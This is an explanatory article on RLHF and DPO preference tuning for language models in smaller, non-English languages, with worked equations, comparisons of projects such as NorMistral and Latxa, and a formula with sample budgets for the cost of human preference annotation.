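# Human preference tuning (RLHF and DPO) for non-English language models: what the annotation costs and what it gains

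## What preference tuning adds to instruction tuning

In preference tuning, developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair marked to show which answer is better, and adjust a chat model towards the better one. This stage follows pretraining on a very large body of text and instruction tuning on prompts with example answers. Its two best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* that the great majority of the research behind these methods concerns English and Chinese. Teams working in other languages often stop after instruction tuning because they lack comparisons judged by native speakers. The problem is worst in smaller languages, meaning those with little training data and few annotators for AI work, however many people speak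 them.

### One prompt, two answers

A model asked in Norwegian for a line to end a message to a friend might answer "jeg vil se deg neste gang", a word-for-word rendering of "I will see you next time", or "sees neste gang", which sounds like something a Norwegian would write. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) gave their annotators this contrast as an example of translationese, the unnatural wording that translation leaves in a text.

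Pretraining teaches a model only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in running text. Without further training, the model treats a request as text to continue, so it may follow the Norwegian request with three more requests. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example using the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with fragments of web pages about gambling law and plant breeding. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that had also gone through the later training stages, answered in two sentences and stopped.

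Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), produces most of that change. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and continue the next-token training on them, usually scoring only the answer's tokens. If the data include the Norwegian request with "sees neste gang" as its answer, each pass makes that wording more likely. But the training signal includes no information about "jeg vil se deg neste gang". Making one answer more likely slightly lowers the combined probability of all the others, so a competing answer that already had a high probability can stay near the top. If the example answers are translations, instruction tuning will even make that competing answer more likely.

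A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Each annotator's verdict on a pair is called a judgment. Training on such pairs moves the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, so it gets evidence of what to avoid. Comparisons also help when neither answer contains a mistake. Lambert gives the example of two fluent replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. One brusquely tells the user to stop overthinking, while the other sympathises and suggests a single practice run. Training on the warm reply alone would teach its wording, whereas the comparison shows how it differs from the brusque one.

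Comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) observes. An annotator who would struggle to write a good answer about tenancy law can often still pick the better of two.

Training a model on the same chosen answers with and without the rejected ones tests how much the contrast between them contributes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, using answers that came only from models weaker than the one being trained. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and code. Instruction tuning on the chosen answers lowered its average to 56.1, because it was learning to imitate weaker models. DPO on the same chosen answers, each paired with its rejected partner, raised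 the original model's average to 64.5. That gain of 0.6 points is small, and Meta had already preference-tuned the model. The gap of more than eight points between the two methods is better evidence of what the contrast contributes.

A second experiment by Geng and colleagues isolates the mechanism using the number of bold headings in an answer, a trait nobody would want more of. Their starting model, a smaller Llama, produced an average of 5.9 headings per answer.

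| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Instruction tuning moved the model towards using three headings, as imitation should. DPO pushed it further in the direction that separated preferred answers from rejected ones, until nearly every word was its own heading. Training on comparisons can therefore make a model better than any answer in its data, which is useful for a language where nobody has excellent answers available. But the comparisons set no limit on this change. If annotators in some language favour longer or more formal answers, the model can become excessively long-winded or formal, which is why both RLHF and DPO restrain how far it moves from its starting point.

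### RLHF step by step

Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, and later applied it to text summarization. Its standard form for chat models comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's reworking of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT in detail. The process starts from an instruction-tuned model.

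That model first produces several answers to each prompt, which differ because it picks tokens partly at random. Annotators then judge them. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. This is an efficient way to collect pairs, since a ranking of four answers contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36.

Next, developers train a reward model on the judgments. A reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it returns a single number for a prompt and an answer instead of a prediction of the next token. The number should predict how much people would prefer the answer. To connect scores with judgments, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for contests between two items. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

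$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of 1 means that the judge picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the difference matters, so the scores have no natural zero. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judgments that annotators actually gave as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one.

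Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator takes part. The quantity to maximise is the average score minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this step. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, training soon produces answers that score well but read badly. With $\beta$ at 0.1,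 an answer that scores 2.0 and whose log-probability has risen by 5 since the start has a penalised score of $2.0 - 0.1 \times 5 = 1.5$.

The quantities in the original InstructGPT work were these:

| Stage | Training prompts | Contribution of the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 12,725 | One written answer per prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers per prompt |
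| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | None |

The rankings in the middle row yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. About 40 contractors did the labelling. They agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons, and usually only one of them labelled each comparison, to save money, so the reward model's training data was quite noisy. The model predicted the preferences of contractors outside its training data 69.6% of the time, not far below the contractors' rate of agreement with one another.

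Judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of an instruction-tuned GPT-3 of the same size in 73.4% of comparisons, a figure called the win rate. This comparison is the relevant one for a team deciding whether to add preference tuning, and the gain is large, but about 96% of the prompts were in English. Ouyang and colleagues also tried other languages informally. The model could write a story in French when asked, but it often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

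These numbers are historical, and nobody needs to match them. Lambert describes 2026 training recipes in which preference tuning is one of many methods, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and the merging of several specialist models. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, already used about a million preference pairs, most of them not judged by humans.

### DPO

RLHF is awkward to run. It needs a separate reward model, and the model in training has to generate text throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found that, on paper at least, a team can skip both. The penalised objective above has an exact solution: the best possible model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one. Nobody can compute the rescaling factor, which is a sum over every possible answer. But one can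 turn the equation round and express the reward through the model's own probabilities, and since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the factor cancels. What is left is a loss that needs only the preference pairs and two copies of the model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s(y_c) - \beta\, s(y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

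- $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$, the product of its token probabilities. $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training changes.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model, normally the instruction-tuned model from which training began.
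- $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss holds the model to that reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function again, and $\log$ the natural logarithm.

The shift $s(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. The margin is the difference between the two terms inside the brackets.

The Norwegian pair shows how the loss changes when $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, the two copies are identical, so both shifts and the margin are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693. If an update, made unrealistically large to keep the numbers round, raised the log-probability of "sees neste gang" by 2 and lowered that of "jeg vil se deg neste gang" by 4, the first phrase would become about seven times as likely as before and the second about 1/55 as likely. The margin would be $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-4) = 0.6$. Since $\sigma(0.6)$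 is about 0.646, the loss would fall to about 0.437.

Each update is weighted by how wrong the model's implied ranking still is, and that weight has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.35, so the next update on this pair will be smaller. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the same movement would have given a margin of 3 and a loss of 0.049, so further updates would be small. This is how a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. When Dang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in 23 languages, they tried $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 and used 0.5 for their DPO runs.

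The loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the log-probability of the good phrase in the example had fallen by 1 and that of the bad one by 7, the margin would still be 0.6 and the loss still 0.437. Lambert warns that in practice both answers often become less likely, the rejected one more so, and the lost probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the data. In a smaller language, those could include clumsy wording or English. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence of progress by itself, and someone who speaks the language should read sampled answers during training.

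### Fixed answers and fresh ones

Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, which may come from any model or from people. On-policy training uses new answers sampled from the model as it changes during training. RLHF with reinforcement learning is on-policy and usually uses the PPO or RLOO algorithm.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, limits how far one update can shift the probability of any token. It also trains an additional network to predict how well an answer will score, so that training reinforces only answers that score better than expected. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) calculates the expected score with less computation, by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing each score with the average of the others. If three answers score 3, 2 and 1, the best is 1.5 above the average of the other two and becomes more likely, the worst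 is 1.5 below and becomes less likely, and the middle one equals the average, so it is not pushed either way.

Both algorithms need the reward model in memory and spend much of their time generating text. DPO needs no reward model and generates no text during training, and a team can compute the reference probabilities in advance and store them. Lambert advises most practitioners to begin with DPO and comparisons made by AI, but notes that on-policy methods tend to perform slightly better in controlled tests. Comparing the two kinds of method across languages requires evidence from cross-lingual training.

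The source of the answers also matters in a smaller language because a fixed set often contains translations, and a model trained on them picks up their phrasing. Samuel and colleagues took NorMistral 11B, a model with extensive pretraining on Norwegian, and taught it the chat format with 1,000 English examples. They then trained one copy on machine-translated answers through instruction tuning. The other copy went through on-policy training on the same prompts, with eight sampled answers to each, so it never trained on a translated answer. Five native speakers compared the fluency of the two models on 100 prompts, and the on-policy model won 67.5% to 32.5%, with ties counting as half a win for each side. The result shows that the source of the training answers affects fluency enough for native speakers to notice, but it does not show which model was more helpful.

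On-policy training can only strengthen phrasing the model already sometimes produces. If "sees neste gang" never appears in the samples, no reward can make it more common. NorMistral could produce good Norwegian because of its pretraining.

The two approaches also overlap more than their names suggest. Rafailov and colleagues intended DPO to use pairs sampled from the same model it then trains, and some teams repeat that sampling during training. By contrast, Lambert reports that two open projects in 2025 took every chosen answer from a large Qwen model and every rejected one from a tiny Qwen model, relying on the difference in size to make the chosen answers better. If the large model's answers in a smaller language also contain translationese, these comparisons don't train the model to avoid it.

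### What the process needs in any language

The mathematics of preference tuning is the same in any language. A team always needs prompts, a model that can produce candidate answers, judges, and a test.

OpenAI had contractors write the earliest prompts because no users were sending instructions yet, and later took most prompts from its customers. A team without users can write its own prompts or translate existing ones. Dang and colleagues machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages. Translated prompts harm the model less than translated answers, because the model learns to produce the answers and only takes the prompts as input. But the translated prompts reflect what English speakers wanted to know.

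The candidate answers must differ in a way a judge can detect. In the experiment with bold headings, pairs with equal numbers of headings taught the model almost nothing. At least some of the candidates should also be in the right language. After training on the 1,000 English examples, NorMistral sometimes answered Norwegian prompts in English, and about 50 steps of on-policy training fixed this.

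Judges have to be able to read the language they are judging. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip prompts that they lacked the expertise to assess, but some contractors used a translation service for simple instructions in languages they did not speak. Translation would be useless for the Norwegian pair, because "jeg vil se deg neste gang" becomes a good English sentence. People with native command of a language and time to spare are scarce, and Dang and colleagues describe good preference data as "virtually non-existent in many languages". An AI judge, a language model that follows written instructions to compare or score answers, can take the place of a human annotator. The one that Samuel and colleagues used for training was given the prompt, an English reference answer and the Norwegian answer, and scored the Norwegian answer from 1 to 10 on criteria such as correctness, safety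 and conciseness. Its instructions capped the score for any English reply to a Norwegian prompt at 2.

The test needs prompts that were not used in training, and its baseline should be the instruction-tuned model from which preference tuning started, because instruction tuning alone would be enough to beat the raw pretrained model. Anyone reporting a win rate must also state how ties were counted. In the Norwegian comparison about a third of the pairs were ties, and the 67.5% win rate counts each tie as half a win. That corresponds to roughly 51 wins, 33 ties and 16 losses in every hundred pairs. The same result would be 51% if only wins counted and 76% if ties were left out. Dang and colleagues report wins and losses separately. Their starting model beat Google's Gemma 1.1 in 62.1% of comparisons and lost 29.4%, so the remaining 8.5% were ties.

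## Why many teams stop at instruction tuning

After instruction-tuning a model in a smaller language, a team may still have some money, some computing time and a few native speakers willing to help. It could use them for preference tuning, or to collect more text in the language, add example answers or test the existing model. The reasons for choosing one of the other options over preference tuning are mostly practical, and a team can check each against its own situation.

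### What a small team lacks

Teams working outside English often lack example answers as well as native judgments. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) reports finding no open instruction datasets that people had originally written in French and only a few in Chinese, so the researchers ran their DPO experiments only in Chinese. They used the existing answers as the chosen ones and made clumsier, rejected versions by paraphrasing them or translating them into English and back. For *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Sainz, Perez and colleagues set out to build a Basque chat model but found no public Basque instruction dataset at all. The votes they collected to test their models became the first Basque preference dataset.

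Even a team with willing judges needs a model that can write answers good enough to compare. Sainz and colleagues knew of no open model family that wrote correct Basque, and the one they used, Llama 3.1, often made substantial errors. A model cannot learn a correct phrase from comparisons between answers that all lack it.

Basque speakers rated the language of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet above that of every 8-billion-parameter model in the same study, which gives teams a reason to train on answers from proprietary models, but licences can forbid this. *Got Compute, but No Data* (Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo, 2025) describes the training of a chat version of Poro 34B, a Finnish and English model, and reports that most of the available datasets came from language models with restrictive licences, a particular problem for commercial use. Even a dataset with a permissive licence may contain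 material that isn't free to use. The team chose HelpSteer2, an English preference dataset, because its licence allowed commercial use, and later learned that it included prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared ChatGPT conversations with questionable legal status.

The Korean telecom company KT excluded every dataset with commercial restrictions or an uncertain legal position from post-training, according to *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026). Another way to reduce the problem is to generate answers only with open models, as Sainz and colleagues did. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), on a model for 35 mostly European languages, describes the same approach for part of its instruction data. Open models have licences too, so a team should check the terms of both the dataset and the model used to generate the answers. If it plans to use a proprietary model as an AI judge,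 it should check that the terms allow that as well.

A team that finds usable preference pairs and trains on them may still have no way to show that the model improved. Zosa and colleagues point out that two popular tests of chat models, MT-Bench and IFEval, were built for English. They machine-translated IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as "reply in JSON", and dropped 31 of its 541 prompts because these asked for languages their model did not cover. A multilingual version of IFEval came out while they were revising their paper, but it did not include Finnish. *UCCIX* (2024) reports an Irish translation of MT-Bench that native speakers corrected. Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026) built a new set of five Hebrew tests for chat models in *Dicta-LM 3.0* because the existing Hebrew leaderboard was designed for base models. Preparing such tests takes native speakers'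 time, and a team has to do it before it can learn whether preference tuning was worth the cost.

### Spending on text first

The last reason for stopping is that other spending may bring more. Sainz and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on this. They took Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in three versions: Meta's pretrained model, the same model after further pretraining on Basque, and Meta's finished chat model. They trained each on combinations of three materials:

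- 4.3 million Basque documents, or roughly 3.5 billion tokens.
- A million English instructions with answers, which they sampled from Meta's chat model. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, the chat model writes a plausible request, which it then answers.
- Basque translations of those instructions and answers, which their own Basque-pretrained model produced.

The comparison covered 18 models of this size, excluding redundant combinations. It used 14 Basque benchmarks and an arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The arena collected 12,890 votes.

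Plain Basque text contributed most to the improvement in Meta's chat model. The model started with a benchmark average of 51.8% and an arena score of 722, on a scale where the average model scores 1000. Training on the Basque documents alone raised these to 62.7% and 942, and adding the English instructions raised them to 64.2% and 1038. Training on instructions in both languages without the Basque documents reached only 57.5% and 936.

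The Hebrew results are similar. Shmidman and colleagues continued pretraining three existing models on about 100 billion tokens of Hebrew, mixed with English, and the average on Hebrew benchmarks rose by 6.5 to 12.8 points. A small amount of instruction data can also have a large effect. Adding about 400 machine-translated Finnish examples to the English ones raised the share of Finnish prompts that Poro answered in Finnish from 47% to 90%.

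These gains run out. When Sainz and colleagues trained a model again on the Basque documents they had already used to pretrain it, its scores barely changed and sometimes fell. Once a team has used all the text it can find, more text is no longer an alternative to preference tuning.

In the same results, the English instructions added only 1.5 points on the benchmarks but 96 points in the arena. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, which measure a model's knowledge better than the quality of its answers. A team that used only these benchmarks would have seen little reason to add instructions, and it would probably overlook the effects of preference tuning too.

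### Starting from someone else's chat model

Developers usually teach a pretrained model the language first and then how to follow instructions. Sainz and colleagues found it better to start from Meta's English-centred chat model and teach it Basque. The table compares starting from that model with starting from Meta's pretrained model, with the Basque documents included in every case.

| Added to the Basque documents | Arena, pretrained start | Arena, chat-model start | Benchmarks, pretrained start | Benchmarks, chat-model start |
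|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 1017 | 1038 | 60.9% | 64.2% |
| Basque instructions | 985 | 1050 | 59.0% | 63.7% |
| Both | 1025 | 1050 | 61.2% | 64.2% |

The chat model scores higher in every comparison. It also beat the model that had learned Basque first, which scored between 982 and 1022 in the arena with the same training data. But the arena leads are small. By the formula in the study's appendix, a 65-point lead means winning about 54% of head-to-head votes, and a 25-point lead means winning about 52%. On the conventional chess Elo scale, the figures would be 59% and 54%. The 90% confidence intervals of the arena scores overlap in two of the three rows. The benchmark differences, of 3 to 5 points, are more consistent.

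Meta's chat model had already gone through preference tuning, so a team that adapts it gets some of the effect without doing that step itself. How much is hard to say, because the model had also gone through Meta's instruction tuning, and the experiment can't separate the two. The pretrained model was trained on a million of the chat model's answers, so the remaining gap between the two models comes from something it did not learn by imitating that many answers.

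The ability to give useful answers seems to be most of what carried over from the chat model. Voters judged content and language separately, and the chat model's lead was larger on content (21 to 60 points) than on language (9 to 32). The two starting points were within 0.6 points of each other on a test of telling grammatical Basque sentences from ungrammatical ones, but the chat model led by 4 to 5 points on questions from official Basque language examinations. A small safety test suggests that some of the chat model's refusals of harmful requests also carried over.

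The adapted model also loses some of the ability it inherits from the chat model. After training on Basque documents alone, the chat model's score on grade-school mathematics in English fell from 87.2% to 68.4%. With English instructions mixed into the training, the score was 81.2%. A team that adapts a chat model therefore has to include instructions in the new-language training, and should still expect some loss in the languages the model already handled.

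An adapted model can't inherit preferences about the new language itself, because post-training of open models centres on English and the comparisons used in it are mostly between English answers. A preference for clear or polite answers can transfer to Basque or Norwegian. But comparisons between English answers don't include choices like the one between the idiomatic Norwegian "sees neste gang" ("see you next time") and the literal translation "jeg vil se deg neste gang". If the adapted model learns its wording from translated instructions, nothing in the inherited training corrects the translationese.

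### What nine projects did next

Some teams went on to preference tuning despite the obstacles. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of the best-resourced one, a government-funded consortium of six Polish institutions. The table groups nine projects by what followed instruction tuning.

| Source of comparisons | Project | After instruction tuning | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
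| None (step skipped) | Latxa, Basque | Nothing further, but the starting model was already preference-tuned | Sainz and colleagues |
| None (step skipped) | UCCIX, Irish | Nothing further | *UCCIX* |
| None (step skipped) | EuroLLM-22B, 35 languages | Nothing further, but a reward model had picked some of the training answers | *EuroLLM-22B* |
| Translated or synthetic | Poro 34B, Finnish | DPO on English pairs and machine translations of them | Zosa and colleagues |
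| Translated or synthetic | Llama-eus, Basque | Preference tuning on machine-translated data | Sainz and colleagues |
| Translated or synthetic | Dicta-LM 3.0, Hebrew | DPO on 260,000 pairs, mostly English ones and their translations, with GPT-4o judging some of the model's own answers | Shmidman and colleagues |
| Translated or synthetic | NorMistral 11B, Norwegian | On-policy training with an AI judge | Samuel and colleagues |
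| Human or AI | Mi:dm 2.0, Korean | Reinforcement learning on preferences from people or AI | *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* |
| Human | PLLuM, Polish | Preference tuning with a new dataset of about 100,000 items and recruited annotators | Kocoń and colleagues |

Some teams that skipped preference tuning still drew on preferences indirectly. Sainz and colleagues left the step out because it would have doubled the number of experiments and the human evaluation, but their best models still benefited from Meta's preference tuning. The EuroLLM team pretrained its model from scratch, so it had no earlier preference tuning to inherit, but it used a reward model to build part of its instruction data. Several open models answered each prompt, the reward model chose the best answer, and the team trained the new model on only the chosen answers, using ordinary instruction tuning.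 The Irish project, from 2024, described instruction tuning itself as the way to bring a model closer to human preferences, so readers can't tell from the word "aligned" which steps a model went through.

Two more projects went on to preference tuning. *Kanana* (2025) describes training a reward model for a family of Korean and English models, then tuning them first on a fixed set of answers and later on newly generated ones. In *TOWER+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues added preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to a recipe for multilingual models that specialise in translation.

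### Whether to skip the step

A team with access to a good open chat model has a reasonable case for stopping at instruction tuning. Sainz and colleagues applied their recipe to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, using Basque documents and English instructions but no Basque instructions or preference pairs. The resulting model scored 1141 in the arena, against 1153 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1188 for GPT-4o, two of the leading models when the study began. Voters rated the three roughly equal on language quality. The 8-billion-parameter version of the recipe took about 1,900 GPU-hours, which is within reach of many university groups.

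Native speakers' limited time is another reason to stop at instruction tuning. In a smaller language, the people who could judge training pairs are often the same people who could identify problems in the model's answers. If they spend all their hours on training pairs, nobody is left to check whether the training helped. Early results were also discouraging. Okapi, a 2023 project that applied RLHF in 26 languages, found only slight gains over instruction tuning. And a new open chat model may arrive next year with better Basque and more thorough preference tuning, at no cost to the team.

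The main weakness in this argument is that the Basque study compared which models to start from, not when to stop training. None of its own models went through preference tuning in Basque, so the study can't show what that step would have added. Sainz and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest using their votes for such tuning. If anything, their result slightly favours preference tuning, since the better starting model had already been through it, though in English and alongside much other training.

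Teams that went on to preference tuning do report gains. In the Norwegian experiment, native speakers found the on-policy model more fluent than one instruction-tuned on translated answers. *Kanana* reports that each stage of preference tuning improved on the instruction-tuned model, at several sizes. KT measured a gain of 24 percentage points in safety from reinforcement learning on safety data, compared with models without this training. These are developers' results on their own models. Shmidman and colleagues, who used far more pairs than the Finnish team, published no comparison of their Hebrew model before and after DPO. Still, the reported gains are evidence about preference tuning itself, which the Basque study doesn't offer.

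Preference pairs can also repair a particular fault without any annotators. Shmidman and colleagues noticed that when their model was asked something in Hebrew and then read a long web-search result in another language, it would answer in that language. They generated better answers by adding an instruction to reply in Hebrew, then deleted the instruction from the finished pairs so that the model would learn to reply in Hebrew without being told. This addressed the fault more directly than training on more Hebrew text would have.

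The lack of native judgments is therefore a weaker reason to stop than it appears. Four of the nine projects used translated pairs or AI judges instead, and the Finnish team measured modest gains from doing so. The lack of a fluent model is more serious, but a team can test for it in an afternoon by sampling eight or ten answers to each of a few dozen prompts and asking a native speaker whether any of them is good. If some are, preference tuning can make good answers more likely. If every answer is clumsy or wrong, the money is better spent on text and instructions, even if the model scores well on benchmarks. The test matters most to a team that pretrained its own model, because that model has not inherited any preference tuning and may have the most to gain.

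## Estimating the cost of human preference annotation

A team whose model sometimes writes a good answer still has to work out whether it can afford to have people pick that answer out. Most of the bill is for people's time, so simple arithmetic gives a usable estimate before anyone is hired:

$$B = \frac{N \times J \times t}{60} \times w \times (1 + o) + F$$

- $B$ is the total budget.
- $N$ is the number of preference pairs.
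- $J$ is the number of judgments per pair.
- $t$ is the number of minutes per judgment, including the time to read the prompt and both answers.
- $w$ is the hourly pay.
- $o$ is overhead as a share of pay. It covers payroll charges or a platform's commission, a coordinator's hours and the checking of finished work.
- $F$ is everything else: writing prompts, drafting guidelines, training annotators, setting up the annotation platform and generating the answers.

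The fraction is the number of hours spent judging. Some items in $F$, such as the prompts, grow with the number of pairs, but none depends on how many people judge each pair.

$N$ should be the number of pairs that annotators see, which will be larger than the number a team can use because ties add nothing to standard reward-model training or DPO. At the Norwegian comparison's rate of about one tie in three, a team would need to show annotators 15,000 pairs to get 10,000 usable ones. Both models in that comparison were fluent and the annotators judged only fluency, so a team with more varied answers should lose fewer pairs to ties.

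### Time, judgments and pay

The five native speakers in the Norwegian study each judged 300 pairs. Samuel and colleagues report that this took each of them roughly 15 to 20 hours, or 3 to 4 minutes per judgment. The team chose the 100 prompts with the longest reference answers to have enough text to compare fluency fairly, so an ordinary mix of prompts would probably go faster. But the guidelines told annotators to ignore factual errors, and annotators who also have to check facts will need longer.

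Short answers take far less time to annotate. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) paid crowd workers $18 an hour to assess English answers averaging about 50 words. They spent $1,000 on 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings of single answers. If all of it went on wages, it paid for about 56 hours of work, or 33 seconds per item. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a range of 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair for mostly English data.

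Because the spread is so wide, a team should time its own annotators on about 50 pairs from its own model. The formula should use the mean, since a few very slow pairs can account for much of the total time. Until then, 3.5 minutes, the middle of the Norwegian range, is a cautious starting value.

Projects also differ in how many people judge each pair. OpenAI usually used one annotator for InstructGPT, Bansal and colleagues used four, and the Norwegian study used five, though for a test, not training. For a rough estimate of how much extra judgments improve accuracy, suppose that every pair has a better answer and that annotators pick it with the same probability $q$, independently of one another. Two annotators then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. OpenAI's annotators agreed about 73% of the time, which implies that $q$ is about 0.84. The majority of three annotators is right with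 probability $q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$, or about 0.93.

A budget of 30,000 judgments could produce 30,000 pairs with about 16% of the labels wrong, or 10,000 pairs labeled by majority vote, with three judgments each and about 7% wrong. But annotators often disagree because their tastes differ, and a majority vote doesn't make one preference correct. For training data, collecting a single judgment on more pairs is defensible if the team has enough prompts. A test set is small and later decisions depend on it, so it's worth collecting several judgments per pair.

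Hourly pay varies more than either of these. Native speakers earned $18 an hour writing answers and judging preferences for *CARE* (2025), a dataset of questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) reports the same rate, which it describes as higher than usual, for 50 students who labelled and translated safety data in seven languages, including Burmese, Filipino and Thai. Native speakers who labelled social-media posts about rumours for *SCRum-9* (2025) earned $20 an hour.

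The official consultant rates in *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments, are far lower: about $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10 to $14 in Kenya. The Indian rate is 55 cents an hour over an eight-hour day. A 1,750-hour job would cost less than $1,000 at that rate and $35,000 at $20 an hour.

A budget shouldn't rely on the low figure. People who write a language well enough to judge it may have better-paid work available, and when annotators leave halfway, their training is lost. The company Translated, one of the two suppliers for Nvidia's preference dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), ensures that its active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage. A team that hires directly should treat that as the minimum.

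### Three worked budgets

Take 10,000 pairs with three judgments each. At 3.5 minutes per judgment, the 30,000 judgments need 1,750 hours, which cost $43,750 at an assumed $25 an hour before overhead. The table repeats this for 1,000 and 60,000 pairs and adds the other parts of the formula. Its remaining assumptions are:

- Twenty part-time annotators each work 10 hours a week.
- Overhead is 30% of the pay for judging.
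- Every pair has its own prompt, and a native speaker writes one in two minutes at the same hourly pay.
- All 20 annotators go through training like that for *SCRum-9*, which consisted of a 40-minute session and 60 test items. With pairs at 3.5 minutes each, that is a little over four hours per person.
- Guidelines, the platform and the generation of answers cost $5,000 together.

| | 1,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs | 60,000 pairs |
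|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 3,000 | 30,000 | 180,000 |
| Hours of judging | 175 | 1,750 | 10,500 |
| Weeks for 20 annotators | 0.9 | 8.8 | 52.5 |
| Pay for judging | $4,375 | $43,750 | $262,500 |
| Overhead | $1,313 | $13,125 | $78,750 |
| Writing prompts | $833 | $8,333 | $50,000 |
| Training annotators | $2,083 | $2,083 | $2,083 |
| Guidelines, platform, generation | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
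| Total | $13,604 | $72,291 | $398,333 |
| Total per pair | $13.60 | $7.23 | $6.64 |

For 1,000 pairs, judging makes up less than a third of the total cost. A pilot of that size could use five annotators instead of 20. Training them would cost about $520, and the judging would take three and a half weeks. Much of the remaining spending would also serve a larger project, because the guidelines and the platform are needed only once.

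At 60,000 pairs, the schedule is a bigger concern than the saving per pair, because the model that generated the answers could become obsolete during a year of annotation. The table's schedule is probably optimistic, since it assumes that 20 people produce about 3,400 judgments a week, whereas fewer than 20 annotators at Skywork produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week over about nine months.

Because the first part of the formula is a product, moderate errors in several factors compound into a large one. Pay for 10,000 pairs would be about $2,300 with one 33-second judgment per pair, but about $83,000 with five 4-minute judgments per pair. Budgeting carefully for the platform can't make up for a poor estimate of the time per judgment.

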